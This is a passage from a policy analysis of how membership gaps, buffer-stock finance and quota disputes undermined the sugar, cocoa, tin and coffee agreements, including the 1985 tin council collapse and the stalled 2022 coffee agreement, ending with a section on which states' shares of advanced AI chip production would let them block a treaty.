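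Members aimed to keep the price between 11 and 21 cents a pound, and the minimum later rose to 13. By 1983 the price was 6 to 7 cents, which the European Commission described as the lowest in constant dollars for over forty years. At 6.5 cents, an exporter earned about $143 a tonne, compared with $287 at the 13-cent minimum.

*U.S. Sweetener/Sugar Issues and Concerns* (1984), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found the sugar agreement ineffective primarily because the Community's members were not parties. Brazil had already complained under the GATT, the main world trade agreement of the time, that the refunds gave the Community an unfair share of the market and hampered the sugar agreement. Their shared view is more persuasive because Brazil and the United States had different interests, Brazil as a competing exporter and the United States as a large importer.

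In his chapter for Prakash (2011), *Safeguarding food security in volatile global markets*, the economist Christopher Gilbert blames the growth of European production and also the United States' decision in 1962 to close its market to Cuba, then the largest exporter. But that decision was about twenty years old by the time the price fell to 6 cents, so it explains the long-standing weakness of the sugar agreements better than it explains the slump.

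American buyers could also switch to high-fructose corn syrup. In early 1979, however, GAO's *Sugar and Other Sweeteners* (1979) reported that cheap sugar was depressing sales of the syrup. Such a substitute limits how far the price of sugar can rise, but does less to explain why the price fell so low.

Membership would have helped only if the Community had accepted a quota well below what its refunds encouraged it to export. It would probably also have wanted an allowance for the 1.3 million tonnes of sugar it imported from developing countries under a separate treaty. A British minister acknowledged in November 1977 (Hansard) that dumping was a danger while these terms remained unsettled. The share condition did nothing to settle them, and it let the agreement start, and later become definitive, without the Community, the exporter whose absence mattered most.

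### Cocoa and the cost of a buffer stock

The 1980 cocoa agreement began without Ivory Coast and the United States. It relied mainly on a buffer stock, so their absence harmed it differently.

A buffer stock does not in itself limit exports. If Ivory Coast had joined, it could have kept exporting as much cocoa as before unless the members also imposed export controls, which Gilbert describes as a supplementary tool in the cocoa agreements. Ivory Coast's absence probably mattered more for the agreement's finances.

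The first cocoa agreement, of 1972, had a levy of 1 US cent a pound on exports to help pay for a buffer stock, according to the Bank of England. Market prices were above the agreement's ceiling at the time, so money could build up before the manager had to buy any cocoa. But at a price of $1 a pound, the levy on 100 pounds of exports pays for only one pound of cocoa, so members would need ten years of levies to take a tenth of one year's exports off the market, before paying for storage. Countries that stay outside reduce the income further. When Ivory Coast shipped cocoa to the United States, neither government had to collect a levy for an agreement it had not joined.

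The cocoa organization could not easily borrow the difference because it had trouble getting commercial credit, according to *Conduct Unbecoming*, a study of the tin collapse (Mallory 1990). A manager with no cash and no credit has to stop buying, however low the price goes. In 1985 cocoa fell below its official floor for a time (McFadden 1986, *The Collapse of Tin*).

The World Bank links the cocoa agreement's financial and institutional troubles to the producers and consumers that stayed outside it. Gilbert agrees that too few countries belonged, but he also blames the members for setting too high a price and providing too little money to defend it during a decade of severe overcapacity. Because cocoa, like coffee, grows on trees, a surplus can last much longer than a buffer stock's funds.

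Ivory Coast joined the next agreement in January 1987, which provides a rough test of whether its absence had been the main problem. Governments still gave up the price controls in 1993, and Gilbert concludes that none of the cocoa agreements ever had the finance or the membership to do more than slightly affect the market. The test is imperfect because the surplus would have strained any buffer stock. But joining committed Ivory Coast to support the buffer stock without taking its cocoa off the market, and the surplus was the larger problem.

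### Tin: fewer members and more to buy

Export limits gave tin producers a stronger tool, but the limits covered a shrinking share of supply. By Mallory's figures, members' share of world production fell from 74 percent in 1980 to 52 percent in 1984. Bolivia had left, and China and Brazil had never joined. These three were the fourth-, fifth- and sixth-largest producers in 1984.

Brazil, which stayed outside the tin agreement, had the lowest tin-mining costs in the world. Its output rose from 6,645 tonnes in 1979 to 44,000 in 1988. In 1984 alone its exports rose by more than half, to 14,278 tonnes, while the agreement's members were holding theirs down by almost 40 percent. Malaysia and others urged Brazil to show restraint or join, but it did not want outside limits on a young industry.

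The buffer stock manager had to buy whatever surplus the export limits left: 51,665 tonnes in 1982, 2,415 in 1983 and 6,727 in 1984. The tin council ended up holding the world's entire surplus because private traders had little reason to buy. Gilbert explains that when an agency promises to buy at a fixed floor price, it displaces merchants who would otherwise have bought at a lower price and waited for a recovery.

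The tin council was short of money. Governments had planned a stock of 50,000 tonnes. Producers and consumers were each to pay for 15,000 tonnes, and the council would borrow to buy the other 20,000. Governments ended up paying for only 20,000 tonnes, 10,000 fewer than planned. If they had divided the cost by the percentages in the treaty's annexes, the United States, the Soviet Union and Bolivia, which stayed outside, would have had to pay for about 7,700 of the missing tonnes. At £7,000 a tonne, roughly the floor price in July 1982, the shortfall was worth £70 million.

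### Borrowing against the tin

Rogers (1990) explains in *The International Tin Market and Public Policy* that the council began the sixth agreement with a large stock of tin and little cash. Banks would lend it 70 to 75 percent of the value of any tin it pledged. The manager used each loan to buy more tin, then pledged that tin to borrow again.

The table follows an invented stock worth £100 million at the start. Banks lend 75 percent and the price stays the same.

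| Stage | Tin held (£ million) | Debt (£ million) | Fall in price that wipes out the council's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| After one loan | 175 | 75 | 57% |
| After two loans | 231 | 131 | 43% |
| After three loans | 273 | 173 | 37% |
| After as many loans as possible | 400 | 300 | 25% |

The council could hold four times as much tin this way, but a much smaller fall in the price would ruin it. Trouble would start well before the price had fallen by 25 percent, because once the council had borrowed all that its tin would support, any fall would entitle the banks to ask for repayment or more tin.

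Forward contracts, in which a buyer agrees to take tin on a later date at a fixed price, let the council buy more tin with the same money. It had to put down only about 10 percent, according to *UNCTAD-VII* (Raghavan, 1987), a news report on the dispute that followed the collapse. The manager combined these purchases with promises to sell tin at the market price on delivery. His buying supported the price immediately, while the sales affected it later. He would get back about what he had paid if the price held, but if it fell, he would have to buy at the old price and sell at the new one.

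The treaty also limited how much tin the council could hold, to 62,823 tonnes according to Rogers. The manager got around the limit with deals called special borrows, in which a broker bought tin for immediate delivery and sold it forward on the council's behalf. The broker owned the metal in the meantime, so it did not appear in the council's reported stock, although the council paid interest and commission. When the buying stopped, the council had 52,540 tonnes in its own name and controlled another 26,845 in the names of banks and brokers, which put it more than 16,000 tonnes over the limit.

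At first, the exchange rate helped keep this going. McFadden notes that the floor stayed at 29.15 Malaysian dollars a kilogram from 1982 until the collapse. The Malaysian dollar followed the US dollar, but the manager borrowed and traded in pounds. As the US dollar strengthened, the floor in pounds rose from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985. New purchases cost more, but the tin the council had already pledged was also worth more, so it could borrow more against that tin.

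In April and May 1985 the pound recovered sharply. In the invented example, a 10 percent rise in the pound reduces the value of the tin from £400 million to £364 million, even if its price in Malaysian dollars does not change. The banks will lend only £273 million against it, so the council has to find £27 million at once, more than a quarter of what it started with.

### October 1985

Members had several chances to change course. In March 1985 the council allowed the manager to trade below the floor, but did not lower the floor itself. Lowering it required two-thirds of the votes in each group, and Malaysia, which opposed any reduction, had enough of the producers' votes to block one alone. In May the council's chairman warned members in writing that the market might collapse and leave debts greater than the value of the tin. On 20 September the manager asked members to pay for financing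 the stock. The producers' association planned to contribute £60 million, but no money arrived in time. The banks froze the council's credit, and on the morning of 24 October the manager told the London Metal Exchange that he was out of funds.

Auditors put the council's gross liabilities at £897 million. Most of this was forward purchases of tin, although McFadden describes a sum of this size as borrowing. Raghavan gives £340 million in bank debt and £565 million in forward purchases (63,504 tonnes at an average of £8,900 a tonne), or about £905 million in total. Brokers would have delivered tin in return for the £565 million, so the council's loss on those purchases depended on what the tin was worth. In March 1986 the exchange settled outstanding contracts at £6,250 a tonne. At that price, the tin was worth £168 million less than the council had agreed to pay.

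Creditors proposed a company that would take over the council's stock and sell it over three years. Governments would provide £200 million of its capital. Most members eventually gave conditional support to a later version, but Indonesia and Thailand rejected it on 6 March 1986. English courts then held that member governments were not liable for the council's debts. In December 1989 the creditors settled their claims of £513 million for £182.5 million.

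Tin sold for £8,330 a tonne the day before the manager stopped buying, and for less than £4,000 by the second half of March 1986. Malaysia closed 30 percent of its mines that year and Thailand 40 percent. Bolivia suffered the most lasting damage. Its output in 1988 was 61 percent of the 1985 level, and more than twenty thousand of its miners lost their jobs. Bolivia had avoided the export limits by staying outside the agreement, but its high-cost mines still depended on the price that members were paying to support.

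### How far absence explains the tin collapse

A British House of Commons committee thought the loss of control over supply made failure inevitable. It argued that with only about half of world production covered, export limits could not work and the buffer stock would eventually need unlimited money. Mallory, who quotes the committee, ranks this problem second, behind the members' failure to agree on whether they were trying to steady the price or raise it.

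The departures of 1982 seem to have played a smaller part. The buffer stock already held 49,385 tonnes when the fifth agreement ended that June, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Bolivia had all belonged to that agreement. World production had exceeded consumption since 1978, and in 1981 consumption was only 85 percent of production. The three countries' departure did not create this surplus, but it left fewer governments to pay for it.

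The United States had added to the surplus by selling about 13,000 tonnes from its stockpile between 1981 and 1983. It sold only 365 tonnes in 1984 and 375 in 1985, so these sales cannot have caused the final crisis directly.

Brazil's tin exports were a growing problem, but smuggling from member countries was a bigger one. If Brazil had cut its 1984 exports by 40 percent, as the members did, about 5,700 tonnes would have stayed off the market, nearly as much as the buffer stock bought that year. Smugglers in Southeast Asia moved about 14,000 tonnes in 1984, roughly as much as Brazil exported, so stopping them would have kept more than twice as much tin off the market as the Brazilian cut. A quota based on Brazil's smaller exports of earlier years would have removed more than 5,700 tonnes, but it would have given Brazil even less reason to join.

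Gilbert gives most weight to the price floor being too high and the council having too little money. Members raised the price range in late 1981, during a severe recession, after secret buying had driven up the market, and the floor then stayed unchanged for three years. Malaysia admitted in 1986 that it had been the buyer.

Gilbert also argues that the members' export limits made it profitable for Brazil to expand. The limits surely helped, but Brazil kept expanding after the price had halved, when it was the only producing country with average costs below the market price. A lower floor price might not have slowed Brazil much, although the council could have avoided many of its purchases.

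High prices had a slower effect on demand. Rogers argues that they encouraged manufacturers to use less tin or other materials. World consumption was about 175,000 tonnes in both 1970 and 1980. He found little evidence by 1990 that cheaper tin had won new customers. Substitution had weakened the market over many years and does not explain why the council failed in 1985.

Exchange rates better explain the timing. Rogers cites a 1988 article in which Anderson and Gilbert suggest that the floor might have survived if the dollar had kept rising against the pound. Mallory thinks the dollar's rise also did harm, because it used up the council's money faster. A stronger dollar raised both the cost of new tin and the value of the tin already pledged, but the council had no plan for a fall in the dollar.

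Secrecy helps explain why the debt grew so large. Members received edited quarterly reports on the buffer stock months late, and the published figures omitted the special borrows. Britain and the Community tried to get better information in 1983, but the members could not agree on a change. Some outsiders knew more, and by February 1984 the Bank of England was warning the metal exchange not to assume that governments would step in if the manager ran out of money. Rogers suspects that a less resourceful manager would have failed sooner and owed far less.

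According to Raghavan, UN officials and delegates from developing countries drew a different lesson. They thought the creditors would have been safe if the council had used the Common Fund, a UN scheme, not yet operating, for financing buffer stocks. Members would have had to deposit a third of the maximum cost in cash and guarantee the rest. Under those rules, governments instead of banks would have borne the losses from defending the same price floor.

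If Brazil, Bolivia and the United States had joined, the tin council would have had more money and less competition from non-members. It would still have inherited a large surplus, and Malaysia could still have stopped it from lowering the floor price. Fuller membership would probably have given the council more time, but that would have helped only if members had used it to cut the price.

### Prices after the controls ended

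If these agreements had been too weak to affect the market, prices should not have changed much when they ended. Gilbert compared each commodity's price with the general level of non-fuel commodity prices, setting the last year of controls at 100.

| Period after controls ended | Sugar | Cocoa | Tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 59.0 | 65.8 | 55.5 |
| Second year | 55.3 | 55.7 | 50.5 |
| Third year | 80.6 | 62.0 | 44.9 |
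| Fourth year | 80.2 | 63.4 | 57.7 |
| Fifth year | 101.6 | 60.7 | 44.5 |
| Average of the next five years | 122.9 | 67.3 | 41.0 |

Prices fell by a third or more in the first year in all three cases. Gilbert takes this as some evidence that commodity agreements had raised prices, but warns that other things were happening too. The tin council's failure left a stock of about 120,000 tonnes, equal to eight months of world consumption, that somebody would probably sell. That alone would have pushed the price below its normal level for a while, but it is less likely to explain why the price was still 59 percent lower five to nine years later. The lasting drop suggests that the old floor had been far too high.

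The sugar figures need more care than the tin figures, which start from a year when the council was propping up the price. By 1983, the year before the sugar agreement ended, sugar had already fallen to half the agreement's minimum price. The agreement was clearly not holding up the price by much, so most of the further fall must have had other causes. For the same reason, the later recovery does not show that the 13-cent minimum was realistic.

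Cocoa is the hardest case to interpret. Its price stayed about a third lower for a decade, although Gilbert himself thinks the cocoa agreements had only a small effect on the market. Continuing overcapacity would explain both.

The historian John Hillman does not accept that the tin collapse discredited price controls in general. According to the International Tin Association's description of his book, he argues that the free market has since produced both extremely low and extremely high prices, and has not obviously served producers and users better.

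### The producers' own association

The Association of Tin Producing Countries, founded in 1983, gave tin producers a second chance to manage supply. It did little at first, but in March 1987 it introduced export quotas intended to cut its members' exports by 8 percent. Brazil and China did not join but cooperated anyway. Rogers reports that Brazil agreed to respect the quotas while attending meetings only as an observer.

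McFadden predicted in 1986 that a producers' cartel was very unlikely to succeed, because some producers would stay out and take advantage of it, buyers would turn to substitutes or recycled metal, and the United States could sell from its stockpile. For about two years, the results were better than McFadden expected. Consumption exceeded production by about 45,000 tonnes over 1986–88, which removed much of the surplus, and by April 1989 the price had recovered to 93 percent of its pre-crash level.

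The quotas were only partly responsible for the association's success. The low price had already forced many high-cost mines to close, especially in Bolivia, so the association needed a much smaller cut in exports than the tin council had. It also did not promise to defend a price floor with borrowed money, so if the price fell, its members earned less but did not run up debts to banks.

The recovery then encouraged producers to mine more. Over the quota period that ended in February 1990, tin stocks rose from 33,200 to 43,200 tonnes, and by then the price had fallen back to its late-1987 level. Smuggling had become a major problem again, and this time Rogers singles out Brazil, whose government had been willing to accept quotas without joining but could not fully enforce them. Southeast Asian governments had not been able to stop their own smugglers either, even as members of the tin council.

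## Renegotiation, expiry and the end of price controls

In the late 1980s nearly every coffee exporter and most of the large importers belonged to the coffee agreement. Its price controls ended anyway, on 4 July 1989. The members could not agree on how to divide the market, and the treaty was due to expire in less than three months.

### Fixed terms and what they reopened

Coffee negotiators stayed close to the Havana Charter's five-year limit. The 1962 agreement ran for a little over five years and the 1968 agreement for five. The 1976 and 1983 agreements had terms of six years each.

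A short term protected importers, who could leave if exporters used the quotas to push the price too high. It also gave negotiators a regular chance to replace old trade figures. But members had to renegotiate the whole agreement every few years and then wait for governments to ratify it.

Expiry also changed which members needed the others' consent. While a treaty was in force, its rules continued if members failed to agree on new ones, which let Malaysia block a cut in the tin floor price in 1985. When a treaty was about to expire, failure to agree would end the rules, so a country content with its market share needed the consent of countries that were not. Coffee had a smaller version of this problem every year, because the Council had to set new quotas. Quotas also affected the next treaty's entry condition, since exporters' votes depended mostly on them.

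### Eight years without quotas

The economic clauses of a commodity agreement control prices or supply, while its other clauses cover statistics, research and consultation. The coffee agreement first lost its economic clauses after a dispute over the dollar, which lost value after the United States ended its link to gold in August 1971. Buyers paid for coffee in dollars, so exporters asked for a higher price to make up for the loss, and importers refused. Brazil, Colombia and other large exporters began holding back coffee on their own. A frost in Brazil in July 1972 pushed the price up further, and the quotas lapsed in December because members could not agree on new ones.

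The treaty was due to expire on 30 September 1973. Members extended it for two years without the economic clauses, and later for a third year. Importers did not want to restrict supply while coffee prices were rising, and exporters thought they could do better without the importers' consent.

Governments adopted a new agreement with economic clauses in December 1975, five months after a much worse frost devastated Brazil's coffee trees. The agreement brought back export quotas during a shortage, but they would begin only if the price fell to an agreed level and would stop if it rose too far. The price was rising, so nobody expected to face a quota soon. It passed $3 a pound in the spring of 1977.

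The agreement took effect provisionally in October 1976 and definitively in August 1977. Its quotas did not begin until October 1980. The delay made the treaty easier to accept but postponed the argument over how much each exporter could sell.

### When quotas fall behind the harvest

These treaties lasted about as long as a new coffee tree takes to bear fruit. If a country planted heavily in the year a treaty began, the extra coffee would reach the market before the treaty ended, and quotas that were fair at the start would no longer match the harvest.

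The 1976 agreement had a partial remedy. Members were to divide 70 percent of the total quota according to past exports and 30 percent according to the stocks each exporter held. A country whose harvests were outgrowing its quota would pile up unsold coffee and so qualify for more. But so would a large exporter with a big reserve, and in practice members settled the shares by bargaining.

An invented example shows what was at stake. Country G, a growing producer, harvests 2 million bags and has a quota of 1 million. Country H, an established producer, harvests 10 million and has a quota of 9 million. Members of the agreement pay $160 a bag. Non-members pay only $80, but quotas do not apply to sales to them.

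| | Country G | Country H |
|---|---|---|
| Income if it sells the surplus to non-members | $240 million | $1,520 million |
| Free-market price that would bring in the same | $120 a bag | $152 a bag |
| Income if it cannot sell the surplus | $160 million | $1,440 million |
| Free-market price that would bring in the same | $80 a bag | $144 a bag |

Both countries belong to the agreement and benefit from its high price, but G has much less reason to keep it. If G expects coffee to sell for $125 a bag without quotas, it will want them to end, while H will fight to preserve them.

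Stopping the cheap sales makes this worse, because G then does better without the agreement at any free-market price above $80. Importing members had good reason to object to the cheap sales, but those sales also made a small quota bearable for a growing producer.

The remedy is to divide the quota in proportion to harvests. G would get 1.67 million bags and H 8.33 million. If sales to non-members continued, each would prefer the agreement unless the free-market price was above about $147. But the new division would cost H about $53 million a year, and H has to agree to it.

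### The breakdown of 1989

Brazil was in the position of Country H. Its share of world exports had been 39.2 percent in 1961, and in the 1980s it still had about 30 percent of the quotas. Exports from other countries had grown, notably in Central America and Asia. Angola, a large exporter before its independence in 1975, had almost stopped exporting coffee because of civil war.

The dispute became public after drought in Brazil pushed the price above the agreed range and the Council suspended quotas in February 1986. The price soon fell, but members did not restore the quotas until October 1987. A group of smaller exporters, including Costa Rica, Honduras and Indonesia, wanted shares to follow an objective formula, and the United States supported them. Brazil refused to give up any of its share. The compromise of October 1987 changed the shares only slightly and left the larger question to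 the negotiations on a new treaty.

The other quarrel was about sales to non-members. Exporters sold surplus coffee outside the agreement, mainly in Eastern Europe and the Middle East, sometimes for half of what members paid or less. American officials objected that their country was helping to enforce a system under which its own consumers paid more than outsiders for the same coffee. Some of the cheap coffee was also shipped back to members' markets with false papers.

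American drinkers increasingly preferred mild arabica coffees, such as those from Central America, but quotas limited the supply of these as well as of cheaper kinds. The United States therefore wanted a new agreement to include larger quotas for mild coffees, as well as an end to the discounts. Mexico and the Central American producers also wanted larger quotas. Much of the increase would have come out of Brazil's share, and Brazil believed it could compete well enough without quotas. Colombia, which also grew mild coffee but had a large quota, tried to save the agreement.

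The 1983 agreement was due to expire on 30 September 1989. Members met in London in early July, could not agree on terms for continuing the quotas, and suspended them on 4 July. They extended the treaty for two years from October without its economic clauses.

Weaker American interest in the agreement probably made compromise harder. *Open-Economy Politics* (1997), by the political scientist Robert Bates, traces American support partly to fear of communism in Latin America and partly to large roasting companies, which got discounts from Brazil and Colombia. The political motive was fading by 1989, but the Berlin Wall fell only four months after the suspension, so the end of the Cold War cannot have been the immediate cause. The United States was also still willing to discuss quotas on different terms.

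If every importing country had been a member, exporters could not have sold coffee at a discount to non-members, which would have removed one of the American complaints. But the dispute over quota shares would have remained. Producers whose output was growing would have had more unsold coffee and, like Country G, even less reason to accept the old shares.

### Prices after the suspension

The International Coffee Organization's average price fell from about 116 cents a pound in 1988 to 92 in 1989, 72 in 1990 and 53 in 1992. At the 1990 price, an exporter had to sell about 62 percent more coffee than in 1988 to earn the same amount, which few could do.

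The smaller exporters may have expected prices to fall less than they did. At the 1990 price of about $95 a bag, Country G in the invented example would have lost by ending the quotas if it had been selling its surplus to non-members, and gained if it had not. At the 1992 price of about $71 a bag, it would have lost in either case.

Some of the fall would have been temporary whatever members did. Exporters released stocks that the quotas had kept off the market, and importers' warehouses filled up. In 1994, after frosts in Brazil, the average price was back above 130 cents without quotas, although a dollar bought less by then.

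Negotiations to restore the quotas failed in 1993, and the United States left the organization that year. Several exporters, led by Brazil and Colombia, formed an association to hold back coffee without the importers' help. They faced a new version of Country N in Vietnam, whose output rose from little more than 1 million bags in 1990 to almost 15 million in 2000. The association gave up the attempt soon afterward. Shares fixed in 1989 would have been badly out of date within ten years.

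### Agreements without economic clauses

The surviving agreements keep only the statistics, research and consultation. After the 1977 sugar agreement ended, governments replaced it with agreements of this kind, most recently in 1992. The 1992 agreement took effect provisionally in January 1993 and definitively in December 1996, and members have extended it repeatedly.

Dropping price controls solved the sugar agreements' old membership problem. The European Economic Community had stayed out of the 1977 agreement, but the European Union is a party to the 1992 one, which did not require it to sell less sugar and so gave it little reason to stay out.

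Members still had reason to dispute their shares, because votes and financial contributions depend on them. According to *International Sugar Agreement, 1992*, a European Parliament voting record on HowTheyVote.eu, governments wanted to modernize the agreement partly because members' votes and contributions no longer matched their relative positions. The Parliament approved the amendments by 449 votes to 25. Because the treaty was amended, governments did not have to negotiate a new one and gather ratifications for it from the beginning.

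Governments in the coffee agreement instead wrote new treaties in 1994, 2001 and 2007. They adopted the last of these in September 2007, but it entered into force only on 2 February 2011, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing of the International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2026). Members extended the 2001 agreement in the meantime, so the Organization kept operating.

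The United States rejoined in 2005 but left again in 2018, as members can do with 90 days' notice. Its departure did not affect the coffee market because there were no quotas to enforce, but the Organization lost a large contributor and much of its claim to speak for consumers. StoneX, a financial services company, reported that Colombia's finance minister, José Antonio Ocampo, called on the United States to return in 2022.

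### The coffee agreement of 2022

The Coffee Council adopted the next treaty on 9 June 2022. Its text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2024), has no quotas or price range. Members mainly promise to supply information and, if they export coffee, to issue certificates of origin, which are now used to compile statistics instead of to enforce quotas. Companies and civil society groups can join as affiliates and advise the Council through a board.

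Governments also tried to end the cycle of expiry and replacement. The agreement has no end date and continues until the Council terminates it, with a review every five years. An amendment takes effect once members with two-thirds of the votes on each side have accepted it. Any member that has not accepted it in time drops out, unless the Council decides otherwise.

Under the International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022), votes will no longer fall far behind trade. Each member has five basic votes, and the Council recalculates the rest every coffee year from the previous four years' trade. Half of these recalculated votes depend on the volume of coffee traded and half on its value, so an exporter of expensive coffee gains votes.

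The entry condition, however, uses votes as they stood on 6 June 2022, and governments with two-thirds of those votes on each side have to ratify. The Council has extended the deadline from 31 July 2023 to 31 July 2027 (International Coffee Organization, *Procedures for membership of the International Coffee Agreement 2022*, 2025), by which time the vote figures will be five years old.

The table is based on a list the International Coffee Organization (2026) published on 24 March. It also includes Angola's ratification on 30 June (International Coffee Organization, *Angola*, 2026) and the EU's signature on 21 July (International Coffee Organization, *European Union*, 2026).

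| Status | Exporters' votes | Importers' votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified | 28.8% (nine countries, Vietnam the largest) | 16.7% (Japan, Switzerland, Norway) |
| Signed only | 54.6% (Brazil 27.4%, Colombia 9.7%, eight others 17.5%) | 74.1% (EU 66.6%, United Kingdom 7.5%) |
| Not signed | 16.6% | 9.2% (Russia, Tunisia) |
| Needed | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |

The EU can block the agreement by itself, because the other importers have only 33.4 percent of the importers' votes. Its own votes fall just short of meeting the importers' condition, but with those of the three importers that have already ratified, the total would be 83.3 percent.

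The EU's delay began well before any vote in parliament. The dates in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2026) show that the European Commission did not propose signing until 9 September 2025, more than three years after the treaty's adoption. Ratification also needs the European Parliament's consent, according to its *International Coffee Agreement 2022*. At a Coffee Council session in March 2026, the EU's delegate hoped to finish by the end of the year. The International Coffee Organization's *Decisions and Resolutions adopted at the 141st Session* (2026) records that Switzerland's delegate complained about slow progress and warned that members could not extend the 2007 agreement indefinitely.

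Brazil has no formal veto, since the other exporters together hold 72.6 percent. But if every other exporter that has signed ratified without Brazil, the total would reach only 56 percent. The treaty would then need about a dozen of the countries that have not signed, most of which hold half a percent each. In practice, its entry into force still depends on both Brazil and the EU.

Brazil signed the agreement on the first possible day, 6 October 2022, and has since objected to how it would work. The International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026) covers a February meeting on the rules the new treaty will need. Talks on the affiliates' board had reached an impasse. Brazil wanted the Organization to remain a body of governments, and the EU's delegate replied that the Council would still make all the decisions.

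Brazil's delegate also feared that changing the conversion factor for instant coffee would affect what its exporters pay. The Organization multiplies the weight of instant coffee by 2.6 to get its equivalent in raw beans, and it planned to review this factor. If the factor fell to 2.3, for example, 100,000 tonnes would count as 230,000 tonnes of beans instead of 260,000. The Organization's chief economist expected the effect on contributions to be small. Members were also due to discuss a transition for some exporting and developing countries that will pay more under the new formula.

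None of this proves that Brazil is withholding its ratification to win concessions. Bolivia tied its ratification of the tin agreement to a demand about the floor price, but there is no record of Brazil making a similar threat. Brazil's delegate even argued that the treaty could enter into force before members had revised the financial and staff rules.

The International Coffee Organization was still working under the 2007 agreement in late September 2026, when its Council agenda had members electing officers for 2026/27 under that treaty. Governments' promises to apply the new agreement provisionally can bring it into force from 1 August 2027. If the shares are still unmet on 31 July 2028, the governments that have ratified can bring it into force among themselves. But the 2007 agreement expires on 1 February 2028, so members would need to extend it again to avoid a six-month gap before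 that decision.

### Did weaker duties make ratification faster?

The table counts months from adoption for all the coffee agreements since 1962.

| Coffee agreement | Economic clauses | Months to first entry into force | Months to definitive entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Yes | 9 | 15 |
| 1968 | Yes | 7 | 10 |
| 1976 | Yes | 10 | 20 |
| 1983 | Yes | 12 | 36 |
| 1994 | No | 6 | 14 |
| 2001 | No | 12 | 56 |
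| 2007 | No | 40 | 40 |
| 2022 | No | Not in force after 51 | Not in force after 51 |

Every agreement with economic clauses was operating within about a year. So were two of the agreements without such clauses, but the 2007 agreement took more than three years and the 2022 agreement has already taken longer, even though both had lower thresholds.

The first column better shows how quickly governments acted when it mattered, because late ratifications changed little once a treaty was operating provisionally. The 1983 agreement, for example, controlled exports for almost two years before it entered into force definitively. As with tin, the times depend partly on when the previous treaty was due to expire.

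Weaker duties removed some reasons to refuse a treaty, but they also made delay less harmful. A coffee exporter that delayed in 1963 risked another year of falling prices without quotas. A government that delays now keeps its seat, votes and access to statistics under the 2007 agreement for as long as the Council keeps extending it. By March 2026 no government had even promised to apply the 2022 agreement provisionally. There was no hurry to do so, because such promises could not have brought the treaty into force before August 2027.

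The 1994 agreement is the main evidence against the idea that weak duties caused the delays. It also had no economic clauses, yet it took effect in six months and became definitive in fourteen. Its predecessor was near the end of its last extension, and after five years of failed talks about quotas, governments wanted to keep the Organization going. A real deadline may therefore matter more than the strength of the duties, although eight treaties are too few to separate the two effects.

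The size of the largest member also matters. The United States accounted for half of the import share in the 1962 agreement, and the EU now holds two-thirds of importers' votes. Either one's internal procedures could delay everyone else, whatever the treaty required of it.

Weaker duties did not reliably keep members in the agreements. They helped bring the EU into the sugar agreement, but the United States stayed in the coffee agreement through all the years of quotas and has left twice since the quotas ended.

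## Which states produce advanced AI chips and could block a treaty

The nine producers in the 1981 tin annex all mined the same metal, so negotiators could rank them on a single measure. No country makes an advanced AI chip from start to finish. A company in California may design it, a factory in Taiwan may make it with a Dutch lithography machine, and a South Korean company may supply the memory. Negotiators would have to choose which of these steps to count before they could write a share condition for chips.

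### How an AI chip is made

The two main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, a piece of silicon that does the calculations, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds data and feeds it to the logic die very quickly. Manufacturers build HBM by stacking memory dies. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

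To make a chip, a lithography machine uses light to print the design on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Factories name each generation of this process in nanometers, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Most current AI chips use 3- to 5-nanometer processes, which rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, with mirrors from Germany and light sources developed in San Diego.

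Other machines etch the wafer, add layers of material and check for defects. Most come from American and Japanese companies, such as Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. Japanese companies also lead in producing several materials, including the light-sensitive coatings that lithography needs.

The last major step is packaging, which joins the logic dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base with thousands of tiny wires. Epoch AI estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC increased the capacity of its packaging method, CoWoS, from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Even so, packaging and HBM still limited how many AI chips the industry could make in 2025.

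The table shows the leading companies' positions at each step. The memory figure comes from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), and the shares for design, fabrication and packaging come from Epoch AI.

| Step | Home of the leading companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | United States | Over 90% of HBM and CoWoS use in 2025 |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | All |
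| Other equipment | United States, Japan | Most |
| Fabrication at 3–5 nanometers | Taiwan | About 90% |
| HBM | South Korea | About 82% in the second quarter of 2026 |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan | Nearly all |

The design figure covers four companies: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

### Fabrication by location

The OECD's *The chip landscape* (December 2025) contains the most detailed official count of chip factories. It measures how many wafers a month factories in each place can process. Its figures for advanced logic cover every process below 20 nanometers, so they include many phone and computer chips as well as AI chips.

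The OECD counts 48 factories with an average capacity of 72,000 wafers, which implies a world total of about 3.46 million, though the OECD does not give one. It gives figures for Taiwan, the United States and China. In *The Chip Landscape*, Kotasthane (2025) reads South Korea's figure from the OECD's charts.

| Factory location | Million wafers a month, September 2025 | Share of implied total |
|---|---|---|
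| Taiwan | 1.55 | 45% |
| United States | 0.84 | 24% |
| China | 0.39 | 11% |
| South Korea | About 0.39 | 11% |
| Everyone else | About 0.29 | 8% |

A country can block the treaty alone if its share exceeds 35 percent at a threshold of 65 percent, 20 percent at 80, or 5 percent at 95. On these figures, Taiwan could block at all three thresholds, the United States at 80 and 95, and China and South Korea only at 95. Together, the United States and China have just over 35 percent, so they could jointly block at 65, though the margin is smaller than the likely error in the data.

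Taiwan's share grows as the definition of "advanced" gets narrower. The market research firm TrendForce estimated that Taiwan had 68 percent of capacity at 16 nanometers and below in 2023, followed by the United States with 12 percent, South Korea with 11 and China with 8, according to Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%*. Taiwan's share was nearly 80 percent for EUV-generation processes.

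With an 80 percent threshold, the United States could block the treaty alone on the OECD's figures but not on TrendForce's. This is probably partly because most of Intel's factories make Intel's own chips. The OECD counts such factories, while TrendForce counts only foundries, which make chips for other companies.

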